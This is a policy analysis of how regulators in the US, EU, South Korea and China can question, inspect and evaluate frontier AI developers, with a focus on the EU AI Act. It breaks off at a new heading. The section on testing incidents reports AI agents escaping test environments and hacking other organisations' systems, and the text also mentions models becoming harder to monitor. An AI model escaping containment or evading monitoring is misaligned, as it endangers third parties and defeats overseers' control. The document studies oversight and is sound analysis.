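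A shortage of staff could make the powers largely symbolic. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the capacity to finish on time. Letting a supervisor delay a launch until the evaluation was finished would solve this problem, but staff shortages would then delay products.

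Such delays are part of a broader worry that supervision would be burdensome. Supervisors could become overzealous, or take on issues such as privacy and discrimination that other regulators handle better. Wills would limit supervisors to the most serious risks and the most capable developers. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups from supervision.

Access to a developer's secrets would make the supervisor a target for spies. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, objects partly on this ground to two Wharton professors' proposal for bank-style supervision. It argues that AI software is too important to national security to share with a government that has failed to stop Chinese cyber espionage and leaks by its own employees. The post is polemical, but Wills also takes the danger seriously and wants strong protection against attacks and accidental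 leaks. Supervisors could reduce the risk by examining models on the developer's premises without taking copies away. An assessment of safety culture would expose less than a technical evaluation because it mainly requires minutes, messages and conversations with staff. These might reveal an unreleased capability but would not let a thief run the model.

National borders limit what any of these safeguards can achieve. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the comparison with bank supervision fails on this point, because bank supervision developed within a single country. An AI developer may train a model in one country, employ its safety team in another and sell access everywhere.

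### The retreat in American bank supervision

American bank regulators are limiting their examiners' discretion, even as Wills and others hold up bank supervision as a model for AI. The dispute centres on the "matter requiring attention", or MRA, a criticism that examiners expect a bank to address. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that examiners have stretched their discretion too far and that MRAs, though informal, often work as "de facto mandates".

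In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to pay "excessive attention" to processes, procedures and documentation. Newsday reported that banking trade groups praised the change and the previous head of supervision criticized it. His successor, Michelle Bowman, said in a Federal Reserve (2025) press release that the approach was "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it.

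The Federal Reserve expanded these instructions in April 2026. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) allows staff to issue an MRA on safety grounds only if a problem has significantly harmed a bank's finances or, left alone, would create "a significant probability of significant harm" to them. Examiners must usually accept the bank's own internal audit as proof that it has fixed a problem. They also need a senior official's approval for a horizontal review of the largest banks, which makes this protection against capture harder to use.

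The OCC and the FDIC followed in August with a binding rule, which takes effect on 2 November according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The rule, OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), defines the "unsafe or unsound practice" that can justify an order against a bank. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have caused material harm to the bank's finances, or be likely to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Critics told the agencies that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not shown this link and that the agencies' own experience did not support it.

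These changes restrict what examiners can do with information more than what they can obtain. An examiner can still question the junior analyst about the new loan. But if she finds that people in the risk department are afraid to object, she may only be able to offer a non-binding observation unless she can link their fear to likely financial harm. An AI supervisor with the same access and the same standard for action could learn a lot about a developer's culture but have little power to change it.

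The retreat doesn't show that examiners need less access. Tarullo thinks they must see a bank's internal information and exercise judgement, but doubts that their agencies are set up to support this well. He finds that American supervision is prone to serious failures even under leaders who favour strong supervision, and that attempts to control examiners can discourage the judgement that makes them useful. Leadership matters too, and he notes that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. A statute that gives an AI supervisor extensive powers doesn't ensure that a later government will want them used.

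The American reasons for focusing on financial harm also fit AI poorly. Bank regulators can measure capital, earnings and liquidity, though imperfectly. An AI supervisor would have to rely more on examining the developer's processes, which American bank examiners are now supposed to worry about less. Opponents of the new rule warned that requiring harm to be "likely" would prevent action against unlikely but very damaging events. Most of the disasters that people fear from frontier AI are of that sort, so a supervisor who had to show that a launch would probably cause one could almost never delay it.

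## The view that documents and access to the model are enough: the EU's rules for model providers

The European Union gives its AI regulator much less discretion than Wills would. The AI Act lists what a provider of a general-purpose AI model must do. The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and test the model to check compliance. It cannot attend the provider's meetings or compel employees to talk. The case for this arrangement is that a regulator can learn most of what matters from the documents and the model.

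### What the Commission can demand

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can require the documentation that the Act already obliges providers to draw up, such as technical descriptions of the model, and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

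Like a bank supervisor, the Commission can request information under Article 91 without suspecting a breach. The main limit is the word "compliance", which means an AI Office official has to connect her question to a duty in the Act, whereas the ECB can ask about sound risk management in general. Article 55, which contains the main duties for models with systemic risk, requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it does not mention the company's culture.

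In the launch case, the official could easily justify asking for the test results. She could probably also get the minutes of the release meeting and the messages about the date, because they are relevant to whether the company assessed the risks properly. She would find it harder to justify asking for everything the safety team wrote that month.

The Act also set up a scientific panel of independent experts, which can ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own work. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, at least a third of the members must authorise this. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, which include warning about systemic risks. The panel could therefore seek data from a provider that nobody suspects of breaking the rules.

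### Who answers

Only people authorised by law or by the company's own statutes to represent it can answer for a company. Its lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The AI Office cannot choose which employee answers. If it asked whether testers felt able to delay a launch, the testers might never hear about the question.

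A well-drafted question could still make a company investigate its own conduct. An official might ask for every occasion in the past year when an employee wanted to delay a release, and what happened next. The company would have to search its messages and talk to team leaders, and it could be fined for leaving out an awkward case. The list would not include doubts that a tester had kept to herself.

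The closest thing to a conversation in the Act is the structured dialogue, which the AI Office may open before it requests information. It may open another before it requests access to a model, to learn about internal testing, safeguards and "other internal procedures and measures" against systemic risks. An official could use this second dialogue to ask how the company handles a tester's objection, since that is an internal procedure. However, the company decides whom to send, and the Act contains no specific fine for declining to take part. A company can be fined for supplying misleading information, but the clause that allows this begins by referring to requests under Article 91, so a court might not apply it to something an executive said in a dialogue.

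### Access to the model

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this to check compliance if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, and it does not need to suspect a breach. The Commission can therefore examine the most capable models much as bank supervisors examine banks, but it has no similar power to examine the companies that made them.

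Before August 2026, the Commission could get access to a model only if the provider agreed. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered in May to let the Commission use its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer. The Commission can now adopt a decision requiring access, and Article 92 expressly includes source code.

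The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August. The Commission's evaluators can ask for a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. They can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. Their access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and can go further.

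The provider must not impose technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds, which matters because evaluators may need to run a test thousands of times. It can also require the provider to disable any logging of what the evaluators do. With such a log, the provider could see which dangers the evaluators were looking for and adjust the model before they had finished.

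These powers give officials access to what employees can use, but not to the employees themselves. In the launch case, an evaluator could repeat the tester's tests on the same version of the model, with the same permissions, and might well find the fault that worried her. But he would have no right to ask her why she had kept quiet. The Commission would also need a separate request under Article 91 to see her messages to colleagues, because they are not part of the model.

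The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, or has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It can build a standing list of experts through an open call, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A provider can object that an expert is not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment. The EU's experts evaluate only models, whereas Britain's skilled persons can look into how a bank's staff raise concerns.

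The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI regulation, broadly supported the draft version of these arrangements. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the legal certainty they would bring and proposed seven improvements.

### Measures and fines

Article 93 allows the Commission to act on what it finds. Christoph (2026) explains in the Lawfare article *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. Binding commitments might give the Commission some influence over how a company is run. For example, a developer trying to avoid a recall could promise to give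 its safety team a veto over releases. Article 94 adds procedural protections from the EU's general law on product safety, under which an authority must give reasons for its decision and normally hear the company first.

The implementing regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including an order that keeps a model off the market. This comes fairly close to the power to delay a release that Wills wants his supervisor to have. But the Commission must find both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, so a tester's private doubts would not be enough.

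The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to breaking one of its main duties, withholding information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the statute has no lower maximum for model providers. The lower figures resemble those that a legal briefing on Mondaq gives for misleading national authorities about AI systems.

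A provider therefore can't reduce its maximum fine by hiding a breach. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for setting amounts but does not expressly authorise them, so the Commission, unlike the ECB, may be unable to fine a company for each day it delays. Article 101 allows fines only against providers, so an employee who drafts a false reply faces no fine under it.

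The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response before it imposes a fine. It must act within five years of the end of the conduct. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts this period. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Whether a request can reach safety culture

The best way to use Article 91 to examine a company's culture is through the Code of Practice. In Measure 8.3 of its Safety and Security Chapter, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture. Besides staff surveys, the measure's indicators include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and internal reporting channels that staff use.

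Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. If a signatory does so, the Commission needs a way to check that the signatory has kept its promises, and evidence about the signatory's risk culture is arguably "necessary" for that purpose. The Commission could ask for staff survey results, the bonus rules for people who decide on releases, or records of how managers dealt with safety concerns.

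The better argument seems to be that the Commission may ask questions about a signatory's culture, although the EU courts have yet to rule on this. A signatory might object that the Code is voluntary and that the Act does not require a healthy culture. A poor culture is not in itself an infringement, but the Commission would be asking about it to decide whether the company can rely on the Code as proof of compliance. It can hardly decide that if it cannot ask about one of the Code's measures. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

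The answers would be useful up to a point. Suppose a company reports that 85% of its safety staff feel comfortable raising concerns. An official could ask for last year's figure and the exact wording of the question, and a sharp fall would be a good reason to look further. But she could not find anyone in the other 15% and ask what had happened. A company that has never run a survey could point to other indicators, and Article 91 probably doesn't allow the Commission to order a survey, since that would require the company to do new research on its staff.

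Providers that have not signed the Code must show that they comply in another adequate way. The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing their measures with the Code's. A provider that does this would have to address risk culture, if only to explain why it has no equivalent measure. If it chose another method, the Commission would have to argue that a poor risk culture had weakened the provider's assessment or mitigation of systemic risk, which is difficult before something has gone wrong.

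Christoph names Meta as the most prominent provider outside the Code. He also notes that, according to the guidelines, non-signatories should expect more requests, and more detailed ones. A non-signatory could therefore receive more requests than signatories do and yet have better grounds for refusing to answer those about culture, which is an odd result for a measure meant to encourage good practice.

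### Reasons to concentrate on the model

An evaluator with full access can find out whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, whatever people at the company believe or will admit. If the tester in the launch case thought the model's safeguards were weak, an evaluation could show whether she was right, which probably matters more to the public than whether she felt comfortable speaking up. A company where everyone speaks freely can still release a dangerous model by mistake, and interviews would not reveal the mistake if nobody there had noticed it.

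The AI Office's staffing is another reason. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the office employs more than 140 people, of whom over 40 are in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which suit them to testing a model or reading a security plan, but less obviously to judging whether an engineer is afraid of her manager. The AI Office may be too small even for its existing tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

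A narrower power also avoids some of the objections to supervisory discretion. A company that fails a test can dispute the method, repeat the test and take the evidence to court. It would struggle to contest an official's impression that its staff seemed nervous. Documents and model access can also cross borders fairly easily. An evaluator in Brussels can test a model in California without the Commission sending anyone there or questioning an American employee.

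These are good reasons to give a regulator access to models, but a weaker case for denying it further powers. An evaluation describes one model at one time. Between evaluations, the company decides which dangers to look for, which warnings to take seriously and when the next model is ready, and its culture shapes all these decisions.

Evaluations may also become less informative as models improve. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, a regulator that relies on access to the models will understand less about the most dangerous ones and will have to depend more on the people who work with them every day. Those who think documents and model access are enough do not yet have a good answer to this problem.

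A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, shares the EU's focus on the model. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to hand over, on request, materials such as code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not take part could not deploy its system, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did so anyway. The threat of a blocked launch would give US officials more leverage than the EU's fines. But the bill covers materials and information about the system, and gives officials no power to interview the staff who built it.

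### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers in late August 2026, though accounts of the exact date differ. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for the first requests, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had already received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also placed the requests in that week.

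One set of requests, on safety and security, covered the protection of models, independent external evaluations, and how companies monitor a model once it is on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later told the scientific panel that these requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

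The other set covered copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Those companies had apparently missed a specific obligation, but nothing in the reports suggests that the Commission suspected every recipient of the safety questions of a breach. The Commission was using Article 91 for routine supervision as well as to follow up on apparent failures. Christoph had recommended something similar in May, arguing that early requests to every signatory of the Code would expose gaps before they became accepted practice.

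#### The "simple request" label

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under some EU laws, the recipient of a simple request can decline to answer but must not answer falsely, whereas a formal decision makes a reply compulsory. Mondaq describes this distinction for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises.

Article 91 has no such distinction for models. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 sets a fine for failing to comply with a request. Under this text, a provider that ignored one of the August letters could have faced a fine despite the title. Its lawyers could have argued that the Commission's wording implied that a reply was voluntary, and a court might have been reluctant to punish a company for believing that. The companies did not test the point. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI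 e da Anthropic* reports that Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that all of them had replied and that the AI Office was analysing the answers.

### Incidents during internal testing

The requests came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments that summer and broke into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that, according to Commission officials on 31 July, both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

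By 9 October, the news agency AWP had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests, in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The European Commission also convened a special meeting of the scientific panel that day to discuss models escaping human control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating the two companies. Constantin, who could not verify the report independently, adds that the companies had first handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. If that is right, it slightly strengthens the case for compulsion, because cooperation alone did not produce the information the regulator wanted.

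Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's answer. He accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as he thought had happened with Hugging Face.

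The official's reading is weak if it assumes that an escaped model has reached the market. The Act defines that as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of business, and a developer whose agent breaks into a server has not supplied it to anyone. Another sentence of Article 2 would support him better, because under it the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent loose on the internet is arguably in those conditions, even if its developer never intended it. The exclusion also does not obviously protect a company whose escaped model was already on sale.

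If the lawyers are right, a provider could refuse to answer questions about an escape because they are not "necessary" for assessing compliance with a law that did not apply. This would also limit questions about culture, because the conversations that reveal most about a safety team tend to happen before a launch. Once a model is on sale, the Commission can ask how the provider assessed its risks beforehand. But if the provider shelved the model or kept it for internal use, the Commission might be unable to ask about the tester's objection.

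On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. Of all the questions made public so far, the last comes closest to safety culture, because a company's reaction to an accident shows something about what it takes seriously. Both companies have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico, so the Commission could also have asked about their surveys and reporting channels. No published account mentions such a question.

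Virkkunen's explanation for the new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic exposed a weakness in relying on what companies report. Both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Such a company could answer every question honestly and still mislead the regulator. Interviewing its executives would not help much, but interviewing an engineer who had noticed something odd in the logs might.

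She also told the journalists that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow, which suggests the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings, despite the October headlines. Later that month, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. They give the examples of computing power and test results, both of which an evaluator could check without interviewing anyone. By early December, neither Uuk nor Mätzler had reported a compulsory evaluation or a fine.

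## Inspection and questioning powers in AI law: the EU's 2026 amendments, South Korea and China

The AI Office's written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 did not oblige any particular employee to speak. If the Office had been checking one of their chatbots instead of the underlying models, it could have questioned staff at their European offices. The EU created that power in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, a set of amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments let officials enter a company and question people there to check a product or a suspected breach, but officials do not monitor the company year-round.

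This approach avoids some of the problems with Wills's supervisor. The company learns what the inspectors have come to check, a judge may review the visit, and officials who leave after three days have little time to become friendly with the staff. The inspectors can also talk to the people who did the work. But something has to prompt an inspection, so they will often arrive after the launch that the tester wanted to delay.

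### The AI systems that the AI Office can inspect

The new powers cover only the AI systems for which Article 75(1) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor. In most of these systems, the provider or another company in its group also developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT qualifies because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. A national authority would supervise a start-up's legal assistant that runs on OpenAI's model, because the start-up did not develop the model.

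The official text on EUR-Lex makes exceptions for systems related to products, such as medical devices, that fall under certain EU safety laws, and for systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. It also leaves out some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

The Office also supervises any AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, gives Instagram, YouTube and Google Search as examples of services whose AI features the Office now supervises.

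Article 75(1) therefore covers the main consumer products of most frontier AI developers, but the Office can enforce only a few duties so far. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, enforcement of the transparency rules and the existing bans began on 2 August 2026. New bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent apply from 2 December. The much longer list of duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, starts to apply a year later.

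### What inspectors can do

While the member states were negotiating the amendments, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described a draft that gave inspectors access to "premises, documents, employees and data", comparable to their access under competition law. The adopted text keeps almost all of these powers. Under Article 75a(4), officials can enter a company's business premises in the EU, examine and copy its records and data, and seal rooms during the inspection. They can also require explanations from the company's representatives and staff, in person or in writing, and record the answers.

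The officials do not need anyone's consent, so they could question the tester at her desk even if her manager objected. However, the duty to answer falls on the company. The penalties apply to "operators", which, under the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, include providers, deployers and importers but not their employees. If the tester said nothing, the Office could penalise the company until it supplied a complete answer, but the Act sets no penalty for her.

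The company might then supply the answer itself, in words chosen by its lawyers. EU competition rules expressly allow something similar when an inspector questions an employee who has no authority to speak for the company. The Commission must then give the company time to correct or add to the employee's answer. Article 75a contains no provision on this.

The explanations must concern "factors or documents" connected with the purpose of the inspection. "Factors" looks like a mistake for "facts", the word in the competition rules. If an official found a message in which the tester told a colleague that the chatbot needed two more weeks, the official could ask the tester what she meant. The company could more plausibly object to a question about whether people in her team felt able to speak up, unless the stated purpose of the inspection included how the company had handled warnings.

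#### Whether the Office needs a suspicion

The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach before it opens a formal investigation. Article 75a does not expressly require such grounds for an inspection, and it lets the Office use its powers before an investigation begins, on its own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone can complain about a system through an online tool, though not anonymously. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the tool does not accept complaints about the duties of model providers.

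In practice, the AI Office will probably want grounds for suspicion before it inspects. If national law requires a judge to authorise the visit, the judge can ask why the Office suspects an infringement, as with an ECB inspection. The EU courts also require the Commission to have reasonable grounds before it inspects a company under competition law, and they may apply the same rule to AI Office inspections. In 2023 the Court of Justice annulled decisions to inspect French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews on which it based its suspicions. An AI Office inspection decision could be annulled for the same reason if it relied on an unrecorded conversation with an engineer who raised concerns.

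Other parts of Article 75a are closer to continuing oversight. The Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain the system, or to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance. An order to keep data could prevent a routine deletion policy from erasing the tester's messages. The Office can also appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance.

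#### Help from national authorities

The Office can ask a national authority to carry out an inspection on its behalf, and the authority's officials then use their powers under national law. A Council of the EU document compares the authorities' general duty to assist with their role in competition cases. Relying on national powers could widen the range of people whom officials can question. Article 75a mentions only current staff, but Dutch law obliges everyone to cooperate with a supervisor within reason, so a Dutch inspector might be able to question a tester who had resigned. The company could object that the Office was using Dutch law to avoid the limits on its own powers.

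### The penalties

A company that refuses an inspection risks the same maximum fine as a model provider that breaks the Act, €15 million or 3% of turnover. The maximum for misleading the Office is lower, at €7.5 million or 1%, and expressly covers information supplied "in reply to a request". An oral answer to an inspector's question probably counts as such a reply, since Article 75a requires the Office to mention these fines when it carries out an inspection.

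This difference gives a company with something to hide an incentive to mislead inspectors rather than shut them out, because it risks a smaller fine. The Office can partly counter this by imposing periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to compel correct and complete answers. For a company the size of Alphabet, the maximum would be roughly €40 million a day. The Office can also recover its enforcement costs from a company that has broken the rules.

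The Commission published draft procedural rules for these cases on 12 October. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a total of ten years. Rijo reports that a company would see the evidence against it only through outside advisers. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. This matters for former employees because their accounts could identify them even if their names were withheld.

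### The older laws behind Article 75a

Most of Article 75a comes from three older EU laws. One is Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance, which means checking that products on sale meet safety rules. Its Article 14 allows officials to demand technical documents, inspect without warning and take samples. It does not expressly allow them to question staff, probably because inspectors can learn most of what they need to know about a product such as a toaster by testing it.

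The questioning power resembles the one in Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003, which the Commission uses to investigate cartels and other breaches of competition law. These cases often depend on what people knew and agreed, so inspectors need explanations as well as files. Assessing safety culture presents a similar problem, except that cartel members usually know they have something to hide, while people in a weak safety culture may think everything is normal.

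Article 19 of the EU's competition regulation lets the Commission interview anyone who consents, at any place, and Article 68 of the DSA is similar. Article 75a has no equivalent. The AI Office can presumably still listen to a former employee who volunteers, but the article sets out no procedure for doing so. The omission seems a mistake, since former employees are among the people most likely to talk freely about a company's culture.

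The orders for access and explanations, and the use of outside experts, resemble Article 72 of the DSA. But Article 69 of the DSA also lets inspectors require explanations of a company's organisation and business practices, as well as its algorithms and data handling. This power would be very useful for assessing culture. A question about who can stop a launch would fit more easily under "organisation" than under the explanations of "AI systems" that officials can order under Article 75a.

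| | AI Act, Article 75a | Competition law | Digital Services Act | Market surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Business premises in the EU | Business premises; private homes with a judge's approval | Premises of the platform and of some other companies | Business premises, without warning |
| Questions during an inspection | Staff must be available for explanations | Staff explanations of facts and documents | Staff explanations, including on organisation and business practices | No express power |
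| Other interviews | No provision | By consent | By consent | No provision |
| Maximum fine for refusing an inspection | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | Set by each country |

The Commission can act under either the DSA or the AI Act when an AI system is part of a large platform. In January 2026 it opened a DSA investigation into X after sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot appeared there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Officials may use information from one regime in the other only if the company agrees, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' explanations of the law. The recitals also make the platform's own DSA risk assessment the starting point for examining its AI system.

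### Whether an inspection can reach the underlying model

Officials who inspect a chatbot will come across material about its underlying model. It is less clear whether they can carry out an inspection specifically to find out how the developer trained the model and decided to release it.

The developer would have a good argument that the Office's inspection power does not extend to models. The power serves the Office's tasks under Article 75(1), which concern AI systems, and Recital 31 treats models as a separate responsibility. Articles 91 and 92 set out what the Commission can demand from model providers, and neither provides for entry or for questioning staff. Models and systems also have different procedural rules. The August implementing regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, applies only to models, while the October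 draft covers only systems.

Competition cases also give the developer some support. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two decisions to inspect Deutsche Bahn because, before an earlier inspection, the Commission had told its officials about a suspicion outside that inspection's subject. The AI Office could expect a similar challenge if its staff arrived to check a chatbot's labels and brought a list of questions about the model's cyberattack capabilities.

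The Office's best reply comes from the new bans on sexual images, which a provider can break even if it never intended its system to make such images. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full test, which is whether the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the images a foreseeable and reproducible result, and whether the provider has adequate safeguards. Recital 12 lists cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse requests as possible safeguards. Officials can hardly check these without looking at how the developer trained the model.

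Under this test, the tester's opinion could become evidence. If she thought before the launch that users could easily bypass the filters, that would suggest the misuse was foreseeable. An official could reasonably ask what she knew, whom she told and why the launch went ahead.

The high-risk rules will strengthen the Office's position from December 2027. If a developer turns its own model into a tool for screening job applicants, the Act will give officials access to the tool's training data. The provider will also need a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. An inspector checking whether that system works in practice would have good reason to ask staff who has the authority to stop a release.

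Article 75a(8) also helps, because it restricts the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation", which means the whole AI Act, including its chapter on models. If officials lawfully checking a chatbot found a worrying message about the model, they could probably use it to justify a request under Article 91.

An inspection can probably examine training and release decisions where they bear on a duty that applies to the system, but the AI Office cannot use it as a pretext for investigating how the developer manages systemic risk. Oddly, the Office can send inspectors to question staff about missing labels on AI-generated images, but if the tester worried that the model could help people attack a power grid, it would normally have to write to the company or test the model itself.

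### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets officials enter an AI company's offices to investigate possible breaches of some of the duties that matter most for frontier AI. Under Article 40, the science ministry can demand documents or send officials to investigate if it finds or suspects a breach of certain duties, or receives a report or complaint about one. The officials may examine the company's books, documents and other materials.

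Those duties include some for developers of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, who must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to manage safety incidents. A Korean official who suspected that a developer had neglected these duties could therefore visit its office, where she might learn how staff had raised concerns before a launch. She could not make a routine visit without a suspicion or a complaint.

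Article 40 does not mention compelled interviews. A general law on administrative investigations lets an agency ask people to attend and give a statement. It normally requires the agency to give seven days' written notice of an investigation, but the agency can skip this if notice would give the company a chance to destroy evidence.

Under the Act, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer. The Act does not appear to set a separate fine for refusing entry. When it took effect, the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

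### China

Article 19 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires the relevant authorities to inspect generative AI services as part of their ordinary duties, and they do not need a suspicion to do so. Providers must cooperate. On request, a provider must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its rules for labelling the data, and how its algorithms work. It must also give the authorities technical and other assistance.

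The Chinese duty therefore covers how a developer trains its model directly, whereas the EU's inspection power covers training only through the rules on systems. But the Chinese duty is limited to explaining data and technology, and the measures do not give officials a right to question a named employee. A request for labelling rules would reveal little about whether a tester felt able to delay a launch. The measures also exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a model kept for internal use could fall outside them.

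A provider that refuses to cooperate can face penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. This gives Chinese officials more leverage than the Korean fine gives Korean officials, even though the questions they can ask are narrower. There seems to be no well-documented case from 2026 in which officials in either country used these powers to question a frontier developer's staff about a release.

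## The view that public disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers are enough

AI laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but neither law gives officials a right to enter an office or question staff. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

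### The case for stopping at disclosure

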